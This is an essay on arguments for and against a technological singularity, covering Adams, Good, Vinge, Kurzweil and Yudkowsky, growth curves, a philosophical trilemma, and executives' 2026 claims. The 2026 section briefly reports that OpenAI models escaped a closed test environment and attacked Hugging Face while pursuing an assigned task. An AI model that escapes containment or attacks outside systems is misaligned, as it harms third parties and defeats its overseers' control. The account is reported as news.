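# Arguments for and against a technological singularity, and whether forecasting one presupposes the shape of the future

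## Where the idea of a singularity came from and what it claims

A technological singularity is a predicted break in history caused by technology, usually by machines that surpass human intelligence. Proponents expect technical change to become so fast or so strange that past experience no longer helps predict what comes next. The idea is older than the electronic computer. Its proponents have disagreed about what will break and why, when it will happen, and whether anyone can describe what comes after.

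Forecasters of a singularity reason from the past to the conclusion that the past will stop being informative. This is odd, and it raises the question of what someone must already believe in order to predict a break in history. The evidence may show the break, or the forecaster may have assumed it by choosing a particular curve or mechanism. The answer depends on the version of the idea.

### From coal power to superhuman machines

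In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. As a rough check, he took the engines of an ocean steamer, 30,000 horsepower in 1905, and halved the figure every ten years back to 1835. This gave 234 horsepower, which satisfied him. He admitted that he had no such figures for earlier centuries. He proposed a doubling time of fifty or perhaps twenty-five years for the eighteenth century, arguing that the exact period mattered little once one granted the acceleration, and then applied a single rate back to 1400 "to save trouble". He chose a formula of squares for a law of mind, adding that "any other formula would do as well". He expected the human capacity to cope to give way, writing that thought had always managed to react to new forces but now "would need to jump".

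Five years later Adams dated the jump in his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" (1909), printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. The essay divides history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years is followed by a Mechanical Phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. Next come an Electric Phase of about seventeen and a half years and an Ethereal Phase of about four, which brings thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the Mechanical Phase ran a century longer, thought would reach that limit in about 2025. After that, Adams could imagine either a very long stationary period or human control of forces on a cosmic scale.

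The lengths of Adams's phases depend on the unit of time he used. The Electric Phase lasts seventeen years because that is roughly the square root of 300 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months shortens the phase to five years. The rule also doesn't stop in 1921. Taking further square roots gives phases that approach one year each and go on forever, and Adams got an ending because he decided that the Ethereal Phase was the last. He presented the whole thing as an experiment and told physicists to try another formula if this one failed to fit the facts.

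The word "singularity" entered this history through a secondhand account of a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann. In the memorial article *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled them discussing how technical progress kept speeding up. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing and did not say who had supplied the phrase. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, rather than climbing smoothly to infinity. Nobody can now tell whether either man meant the technical sense. Ulam also remembered that von Neumann extended his knowledge of history into forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". This method worked well for the events leading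 to the Second World War but badly afterwards, when he thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate.

Von Neumann's own published worry was that technology was running out of room. In *Can we survive technology*, a 1955 essay in Fortune, he wrote that the world in which technology had to advance had become "both undersized and underorganized". He argued that industrial growth had reached the limits of safety, not of technical progress as such.

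The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a different cause in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* page, he opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth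 century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its present name. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces his account of first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He followed this with a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his first publication on the subject. In it, Vinge argued that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will pass into a state as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He had run into this problem in his own fiction, and wrote that he could no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war slowed things down in between.

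Vinge made the full argument ten years later in *The Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He described the singularity as a point at which people must discard their old models, and said the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would cause it. Such intelligence might come from computers that "wake up", large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. In his comparison with evolution, animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" trials in their heads. Minds that ran such trials faster still would be as far from the human past as humans are from other animals. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, although he thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge expected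 only a glut of technical riches.

Enthusiasts had been promising machine intelligence "in thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. At the end of 2026, four years of that window remain. More unusually, he described what would happen if the singularity never came. Progress in computer hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further gains, and the world would be left with very powerful machines that never became intelligent.

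Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made the idea famous but weakened it by holding that growth rates stay finite throughout. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he describes a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases this on the law of accelerating returns, his claim about exponential trends in technology. He thinks the change will look like a rupture only to people with unenhanced brains. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he repeats that the word "singularity" is a metaphor and still predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity around 2045. He expects people to merge with their machines and become intelligent enough, quickly enough, to adapt, so those who merge may not notice a rupture.

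Although these do not obviously look like versions of one idea, Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds three features in every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, meaning minds that far exceed the best human ones. Adams had acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence. Kurzweil's discontinuity is only a limit on what people today can grasp, and Eden traces that part of the idea to the black hole, whose horizon nobody can see past, rather than to mathematical infinity. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, also trace the idea from Adams to Kurzweil, and conclude that people who argue about it disagree less about technology than about history. The points in dispute are whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and what path technology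 takes over the long run.

### Three kinds of growth

The last of those disagreements is partly about growth curves, which writers on the singularity often don't clearly distinguish. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that doubles every thirty years eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes thirty years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into sixty years, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

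In the table each quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 in year 30. The logistic one has a ceiling of 4.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 4.0 | infinite | 3.0 |
| 90 | 8.0 | no value | 3.6 |

The columns barely differ for thirty years. Only the hyperbolic one contains a singularity in the mathematical sense, and no physical quantity could reach infinity, so even there the infinity mostly means that the formula must fail before the date arrives. Kurzweil explains the term "singularity" by drawing the curve of 1 divided by *x*, which rises without limit as *x* approaches zero. But he calls the trends he relies on exponential, or sometimes "double exponential", where the growth rate itself grows exponentially,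 and neither kind reaches infinity at any date. He also speaks of a "knee" in the exponential curve, where growth turns explosive, but an exponential has no such knee. It looks the same from every point, and the apparent knee moves when the graph's scale changes.

So an exponential trend cannot produce a break by itself. The forecaster has to add a threshold that matters, such as the point where machines match people, or a limit on how much change people can absorb. Adams saw part of this in his 1904 chapter, where he allowed that the mind might behave like an explosive and soon return to equilibrium, or like a vegetable and reach its limits of growth, which is the logistic case.

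### Three schools

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, complained that people were mashing them into "Singularity paste". In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, he distinguished three schools of thought and described a core claim and a strong claim for each.

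Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes, whereas technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. Its strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

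Yudkowsky attributes the "event horizon" view of the singularity to Vinge. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past, not merely in its gadgets. The strong form claims that the future after superhuman minds exist is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can know what such a mind will do without being at least as intelligent. For example, the argument holds that nobody can know where Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, will move without playing chess at its level.

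The intelligence explosion is the version of the singularity associated with Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that because intelligence produces technology, technology that improves intelligence creates a positive feedback loop. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, so intelligence rises rapidly to superintelligence before reaching physical limits. At an average of 1.1, a hundred improvements lead to 110 more and then 121, whereas at 0.9 they lead to 90 and then 81, and the process dies out.

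The core claims support one another. If change accelerates, machines that improve on human minds should arrive sooner than people would intuitively expect. If those machines then design their successors, the acceleration has a cause that does not depend on the number of human researchers. And a world shaped by much better minds is likely to be stranger than one that merely has better gadgets.

The strong versions of these claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law to 2099. The law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose smarter-than-human AI arrives before 2099 and starts designing the chips. Under the strong event horizon thesis, nobody can foresee what such minds will do, so the forecaster cannot justify extending the line. Under the strong intelligence explosion thesis, the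 designers now think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, so the line is far too low. The forecaster can keep the smooth curve only by rejecting both theses. The two theses also contradict each other, since the claim that intelligence will climb steeply until it reaches physical limits is a prediction about superhuman minds.

Vinge's 1993 paper mostly avoids the first conflict because he used the hardware trend only to estimate when the threshold would come. A person can consistently trust a curve up to some point and not beyond it, but they need a reason from outside the curve for choosing that point.

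### That a break will come, when, and what follows

A forecast may state that a break will come, when it will come, and what the world will be like afterwards. Good's forecast stated all three. His date was wrong, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. His argument that such a machine would design better ones does not depend on that date, so the error does not count against it. Adams's missed date does more damage to his forecast, because he derived both the break and its year, 1921, from the same rule, and that rule lost its only support when the year passed uneventfully.

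Forecasters usually base the date on a trend and the break on a mechanism, such as machines that design machines. Evidence for one is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. For example, faster chips might bring Vinge's threshold nearer without showing that what lies beyond it is unintelligible. If 2030 passes without a singularity, he will have been wrong about the timing, but that won't settle whether lesser minds can predict greater ones.

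Vinge and Kurzweil differ most on what comes after the singularity. Kurzweil describes the merged human and machine minds of the 2040s in some detail. Vinge told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview held in Elon University's archive of predictions, that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". But his paper of two years earlier had sketched beings that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows.

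## What would count as a break, and what it means to presuppose one

The word "singularity" covers at least five kinds of break, so two people could agree about every event of the coming century and still disagree about whether it included a singularity. Historical records could confirm some of these kinds of break but not all.

### Five senses of the word

The strictest sense of a break comes from mathematics. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) defines a singularity as an infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time. He distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion, which can stop at a finite level. Nobody could confirm such a singularity by observation, because no instrument could record an infinite value. But a formula that reaches infinity in 2045, say, also gives a finite value for every earlier year, so people can check those values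 and reject the formula if the real quantity falls further and further behind.

A break may also be a discontinuity, meaning a sudden, large jump above the earlier trend on a stated measure over a stated period. For example, if a quantity that used to double every ten years doubles in one, it has made ten years of its usual progress in a single year. Anyone with the records can verify such a jump, provided the measure, trend and period are specified.

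A lasting change in the growth rate differs from a jump, although the two can look identical at first. The quantity in the table starts at 100 and has been doubling every ten years. In one case, it jumps to 200 during the first year and then returns to its old pace. In the other, its doubling time falls to one year and stays there.

| Year | Old trend | One jump, then the old pace | New doubling time of one year |
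|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 107 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 115 | 214 | 400 |
| 5 | 141 | 264 | 3,200 |
| 11 | 214 | 400 | 204,800 |

After one year, nobody could tell the two cases apart. Observers can test for a change of rate only by waiting to see whether the new pace lasts.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson described history as a series of growth modes, long periods that each have a roughly constant doubling time. By his figures, as Hutter reports them, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once people farmed, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Farming thus made growth nearly 280 times faster, and industry made it another sixty times faster. If superhuman machines caused a similar revolution, Hanson expected the economy to double monthly or perhaps weekly. Dividing fifteen years by his two ratios gives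 a range from three months down to about twenty days, so a monthly doubling fits the precedents, but a weekly one would be faster than either implies. The forecast rests on only two precedents, but it is definite and does not involve infinite growth, and economic statistics would soon show whether output had begun to double every month.

Vinge's break is a loss of predictability, and predictability depends on who is predicting. Hutter imagines a society of software minds that accelerates while other people stay biological and watch from outside. For a while the outsiders could record events and study them in slow motion, with a growing lag. Later they could measure only coarse physical properties. Since perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, a very intelligent society might as well. The minds inside might notice nothing if their whole world sped up together, and Hutter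 asks whether an explosion that neither group experiences has really happened. Researchers could partly test for a loss of predictability by checking whether experts' forecasts had stopped beating simple guesses on questions they used to answer well. They would need a fixed list of questions, because people might lose the ability to predict science while still predicting birth rates.

Finally, a break may be a change in what human life is like, such as the merger with machines that Kurzweil expects. Parts of such a change are easy to measure, like how long people live or how many have computers in their brains. But deciding whether they add up to a break requires a judgement about what matters, so two historians could accept the same figures and disagree about whether a break had occurred. By Hanson's figures, the Industrial Revolution eventually made growth sixty times faster, yet no single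 year separates the old way of life from the new.

### How a break depends on the measure

AI progress between March and November 2026 looks very different on two measures. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply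 them by about 4.7 over eight months.

Both figures can be right, because a test score can leap while the ability behind it grows at a constant rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model solves every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. On a test whose tasks take skilled people between four and sixteen hours, it scores zero until its horizon reaches four hours, and 100% two doublings later, after just over seven months. The score leaps because the test's makers chose tasks of similar difficulty. If they had spread the tasks evenly across doublings in length, from one minute to a working year of 2,000 hours, the score would have climbed steadily for five years.

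A score also cannot exceed 100%, so the scores of improving models will roughly follow an S-curve on almost any test they eventually master, however their abilities are changing. ARC-AGI-3 was new in March, so it had no earlier trend for the November scores to depart from. The rise was very fast, but nobody can yet call it a discontinuity by the definition above. Scores also depend on how people run the test. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

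Describing growth by a doubling time also assumes that the growth was roughly exponential. Anyone can calculate a doubling time from two points on a rising line, but if the assumption is wrong, it won't describe the months in between. To detect a change in the growth rate, METR has to compare doubling times from different periods.

Whether something counts as a break can depend as much on the clock as on the test. Hutter quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles with every two years of research work and AIs take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. By the calendar, computing speed reaches infinity four years after AIs match people. By the AIs' own clocks, each doubling still takes two years, so there is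 no break.

A forecast of a break is therefore incomplete until the forecaster names a measure. That is no reason to dismiss such forecasts, because some measures matter more than others. When a river rises steadily and overtops its banks, the town beside it floods, even though a gauge in the river shows no jump. But the forecaster still has to say where the threshold is, which for the river is the height of its banks.

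### A trilemma about the concept

In 2023 a philosopher argued that the concept of a technological singularity is so obscure that people should give it up. The target was a pair of claims, that a singularity is likely to happen soon and that people should act deliberately to make it beneficial or at least harmless. The argument has four premises:

1. The concept of a technological singularity has a literal sense, or it has a metaphorical sense, or it is nonsense.
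2. If it has a literal sense, a singularity is a mathematical artefact, which appears in theories but probably never in nature.
3. If it has a metaphorical sense, the data underdetermine the hypothesis that one is coming.
4. If it is nonsense, both claims are meaningless.

It follows that the singularity is an artefact, or that the evidence for it fits rival hypotheses equally well, or that predictions of it have no content. The argument is valid, so a defender has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion does little to weaken their position.

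The premise about the literal sense is hard to dispute. In a simple formula for water spiralling down a drain, the water's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, so water at the exact centre would move infinitely fast, which no real water does. The astrophysicist Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, argues that a singularity in a theory means that the theory is failing and that new laws will take over. His best example is an early model of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. A calculation showed that such electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second. The model would then have an infinitely strong attraction across an infinitely short distance. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over a few decades they replaced it with quantum theory,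 in which the collapse doesn't happen. Hut thinks predictions of a technological singularity are wrong in the same way.

Hut is right about the infinities, but what happens instead varies. Atoms are stable, so nothing dramatic takes the place of the predicted collapse. Water does spin faster near a drain, and black holes exist, although the standard formulas fail at the centre of both. So when a formula reaches infinity, the real quantity may level off early or become enormous first. Hut's main example of a technological trend, Moore's law, is exponential and never reaches infinity. His only objection to extending it is the ordinary one that nobody should extend a curve beyond the conditions in which it held.

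Most people who expect a singularity use the word metaphorically, for some event or period in which technology transforms civilisation. The trilemma's objection to this version is that the evidence underdetermines it, meaning that the same data also fit incompatible hypotheses. The usual case for a singularity extends exponential trends in computing, but an S-curve fits early data almost as well. The trilemma's author adds that S-curves have a law of nature behind them, since no natural process stays exponential indefinitely. A species in a new habitat, for example, multiplies quickly only until food runs short. On this view, exempting technology would require some special reason.

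This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on the curve alone, but it is weaker than it seems. A metaphorical singularity only requires growth to last until machines pass whatever threshold matters, and an S-curve with a ceiling a million times above today's level might allow that as well as an exponential would. A forecaster therefore mainly needs to know the ceiling's height, which neither the early data nor the general law of S-curves gives. For the same reason, the trilemma's suggestion that the singularity hypothesis is probably false goes too far. If the data fit both curves, someone who concludes that growth will level off soon has also based the curve's shape on something other than the data.

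The premise about nonsense is true, but forecasters can easily avoid its consequence by leaving out the word "singularity". "By 2060 the world economy will double every month" is meaningful without it. The trilemma's author complains that Hanson stretched the word to cover the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and suggests that he could speak of a departure from earlier trends instead. Hanson could do so without changing his forecast. The author also grants that giving up the concept leaves open whether machines will surpass people.

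In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers took a position between the literal and the metaphorical. He argued that if each generation of machines designed a faster and more intelligent one, speed and intelligence could pass any finite level within a few years. He accepted that physical limits would stop the process before it reached infinity, but the result could still be enormous. For example, if the shrinking doublings in Yudkowsky's argument stop after the twentieth, computers become a million times faster in less than four years. Hutter, who agrees with Chalmers on most points, thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a true singularity. But he thinks present computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would still be a reasonable approximation to one. He allows that engineering problems could stop the process much earlier, leaving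 something like one of Hanson's transitions or even less.

The trilemma's author replies that if Chalmers means infinity, he must admit that nobody will ever observe it, and if he means something less, his hypothesis is underdetermined. The admission doesn't weaken Chalmers's argument, which only needs growth to be very large. The charge of underdetermination doesn't apply well to his argument either, because it concerns trend curves and he relies on a mechanism. Finding the curve that best fits the history of computer chips can't alone show whether a clever machine could design a cleverer one.

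The same philosopher has a better objection to the mechanism, drawn from earlier work on a possible slowdown in AI. General intelligence may consist of many separate processes, and nobody has a complete list. Each newly discovered process needs its own research, as do its interactions with the others, so progress could slow even as effort accumulates. This is a claim about how hard the research is, so experience with AI research can count for or against it.

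### The charge of presupposing the shape

The trilemma leaves behind a more general worry about where the shape of a forecast comes from. Critics of singularity forecasts could state it as follows:

1. To forecast a break, a forecaster needs a measure on which the break will appear, and a mechanism or curve that carries the measure beyond the present.
2. The evidence does not settle which measure and which mechanism to choose.
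3. Therefore the shape of the predicted future comes from the forecaster.

The natural reply is that every forecast must assume some structure. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so data alone never determine a forecast. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse assumes a law of gravitation, and someone who expects the next decade to resemble the last is also making an assumption. If assuming a structure were a fault, all forecasts would have it, including forecasts of gradual change.

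This reply defeats the argument as stated, because evidence can narrow a choice without settling it, but it doesn't justify every structure. On a more useful test, a forecaster presupposes the shape of the future by using a method that would have returned the same shape whatever the data had been. Astronomers did not presuppose their law of gravitation in this sense, because they would have abandoned it if the planets had moved differently.

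Adams fails the test because his rule produces ever shorter phases however long the Mechanical Phase lasted, since the square root of any number greater than one is smaller than the number itself. Different historical facts could change his date but not the acceleration. Forecasters who fit only exponential curves have a similar problem because those curves never have a ceiling, as do those who fit only S-curves, which always have one. A forecaster could instead fit both to the figures up to 2010 and check which better predicted the following years. This presupposes much less, because either curve could predict better, although both were still chosen in advance.

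Hanson partly passes, because his forecast depended on the data. If the economy had doubled every 900 years throughout history, he would have had no accelerations to generalise from. But he also had to assume that two past accelerations are a guide to a third, and his growth figures alone can't establish that.

The test applies to methods, and a method that fails it can still give a true answer. A forecaster who predicts rain every day, whatever the sky looks like, will sometimes be right. Applying the test only to the numbers on a graph would also be unfair, because a forecast can rest on other evidence. One eclipse prediction does little to test the law of gravitation, but centuries of observation support the law. Similarly, someone who expects an intelligence explosion may not care which curve fits past growth, but still passes the test if some discovery about AI research would change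 the forecast, such as that each improvement makes the next one much harder to find.

### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several technology executives said that the singularity was beginning or had begun. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in late July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about this incident and other recent advances.

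News outlets explained Altman's remark differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* called it the moment when AI becomes better than people at generating results. An Al Jazeera article, reprinted as the Dominican Republic Post's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'* (2026), reported him as clarifying that the world is moving into it gradually. A machine could generate better results than people without being able to improve itself, so Altman's claim could be true by the Jerusalem Post's definition but false by ABC's.

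Altman's statements about the singularity are hard to put in order. In 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the world was "past the event horizon". In July 2026 he said it was in the singularity, and in December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), who reports the December statement in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that the term has no agreed measurable threshold. In a black hole, anything that falls in crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity, so the first and last statements are consistent, but the July statement doesn't fit with the December one.

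None of these people claimed that anything had become infinite. Musk came closest to describing a jump on a particular measure. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), an internet forum post, reproduces a news item reporting that on 22 November he greeted a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving software with "Welcome to the singularity". Crash records could show whether safety had improved that much, and whether earlier versions had improved more slowly. Even a confirmed jump in road safety would not support his claim, in another post that day, that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived".

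The declarations weren't based on a change in economic growth either. In December Altman predicted that AI would make society much richer by driving prices down, and said that "GDP may go down" while the quality of life rose. If he is right, a measure like Hanson's could show a recession during the singularity.

If a break means losing the ability to predict what comes next, Altman's December remarks imply that it is still ahead. Sanders reports that Altman wants governments to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, so that people can still understand and predict what is coming, which implies that they can do so now, at least to some extent. Altman predicted an end to the common cold, although he would not make a confident prediction about 2029. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares the situation to falling into a black hole, where everything seems the same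 as before to someone who has just crossed the horizon. If the comparison holds, life would feel ordinary both just after the crossing and long before it, so its ordinariness doesn't show whether the crossing has happened.

The critics had to choose definitions too. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives had defined the term, and then tries several definitions. He finds no age of abundance and no merger of people with machines, and he thinks people could still switch the systems off. To test for Good's ultraintelligent machine, he uses ten tasks from a bet he made about AI's progress, and judges that current AI can do at most two. He made this count in the summer, and the autumn's models may already have changed it. Using a list of tasks is a strength of his approach because new evidence can change the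 verdict.

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter take Vinge's definition to require machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. They argue that current AI does neither. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, stay fixed while it runs, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. Fixed weights are a weak objection to Good's version, since a machine can design a better successor without changing itself. Their stronger point is that people still start and direct the training and engineering that AI helps with.

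Riemer and Peter also say that there is no single scale of intelligence for ranking people and machines, so it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. If so, no evidence could ever show whether machines had surpassed people in general, and Altman's claim would be meaningless on that point rather than false. Comparing people and machines on named tasks, as Marcus does, avoids this problem.

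Brian Jackson, a research director whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, set a different condition, that AI choose its own goals and sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face did not meet it, because they were trying to complete a task people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Loss of control is serious, but Good's intelligence explosion does not depend on it. Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, and a docile machine could still design better ones.

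Bauschard gives the clearest criterion in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (late November 2026). He argues that AI now produces new knowledge and that people use some of it to build better AI, and he says the word "singularity" always referred to this loop. His examples include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks proofs step by step, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Bauschard also cites OpenAI's proof that lowered the upper limit on the exponent of matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 9/4. The exponent describes how the number of steps in matrix multiplication, a basic operation in AI, grows with the size of the matrices. Independent mathematicians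 have since written up the argument and extended it.

Both proofs have held up, so AI is making discoveries that people had failed to make for decades. But the proofs don't show how strongly the loop feeds back. A lower exponent means fewer operations in very large calculations, and it need not reduce the computation needed to train any present model. A loop can also die out, as Yudkowsky's chain reaction does when each improvement leads to fewer than one more. Bauschard has named a mechanism that could produce a break, but someone would have to measure its strength to find out whether it is doing so.

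Altman's gradual version is harder to check. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that if the transformation begins while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, each new capability can count as another sign that it has arrived. He contrasts this with Kurzweil's version, in which the break is unmistakable, although Kurzweil himself thinks people who merge with machines may not notice one. Altman could make his claim testable by naming a capability or a rate of progress whose absence would count against it. Without one, it is hard to say what evidence in July 2026 could have shown him that the singularity had not begun.

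## Extending the curve of past growth

The best-known argument for a singularity needs no theory about machines. It extends a historical trend:

1. Technological progress has accelerated up to now.
2. It will keep accelerating for several more decades.
3. Several more decades of acceleration would transform society beyond recognition.

If all three premises are true, a transformation is coming. The first is the easiest to defend, but "accelerate" has two meanings, and the argument can switch between them. An economy that grows by 3% every year accelerates in a weak sense, because it adds more output each year than the year before, but it always takes about 23 years to double. In the strong sense, the growth rate itself rises and each doubling takes less time. World population grew this way for a long time. In *News just in*, Hart (2026) dates a population of one billion to 1805, two billion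 to 1926 and four billion to 1974, so one doubling took 121 years and the next took 48.

The third premise requires the strong sense. Thirty years at a steady 3% multiplies output by about 2.4, and people in many countries have lived through larger changes without calling them a break in history. The premise also depends on which quantity is growing. Computers have become more than a million times cheaper per calculation since the 1960s, yet someone from that decade would recognise most of daily life.

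The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which past figures alone cannot support. As the philosopher Karl Popper stressed, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Anyone extending a curve therefore has to say what those conditions are and why they will hold.

### How growth reaches infinity

Suppose that a quantity N grows at a speed that depends only on its own size:

dN/dt = kN^(1+e)

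The left side is the amount N gains per year, and k is a positive constant. Dividing by N gives the growth rate, kN^e. When e is 0, the rate is k at every size, so growth is exponential and the doubling time stays at about 0.69/k, or 35 years if k is 2%. When e is above 0, the rate rises with N. If e is 1, for instance, doubling the population doubles the growth rate.

For any e above 0, integrating the equation from a starting size N₀ gives

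1/N^e = 1/N₀^e − ekt

The right side shrinks by the same amount every year, so it must eventually reach zero, and at that moment N is infinite. This takes 1/(ekN₀^e) years, which is 1 divided by the product of e and the starting growth rate, kN₀^e. A population that starts out growing at 2% a year would become infinite in 50 years if e is 1, 500 years if e is 0.1, and 50,000 years if e is 0.001. Any e above 0 therefore produces a singularity, but if e is very small, the singularity is too far off to matter. If e is below 0, the growth rate falls as N rises, and N never reaches infinity.

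The infinity also depends on treating growth as continuous. Babies take nine months and factories take years, and if a calculation moves in such steps, the result is still finite after any finite number of steps. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives hyperbolic growth from a combinatorial model and finds that the step-by-step version never reaches infinity in finite time.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

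Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, applied this equation to the human population. In November 1960 he, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Biologists usually expected a population's growth to slow as it became crowded, like that of fruit flies in a milk bottle, which follows a logistic curve. The three argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate. A larger population can organise itself better against hunger and disease, so its growth rate may rise with its size, which in the equation means an e above 0.

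They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and threw out figures that seemed to copy one another. The method of least squares then gave them the constants that fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an e of 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%, which is a good fit for two thousand years of patchy data. Late in 2026 the denominator reaches zero and N becomes infinite. Until then, each doubling takes about half the time remaining. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that by the formula the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

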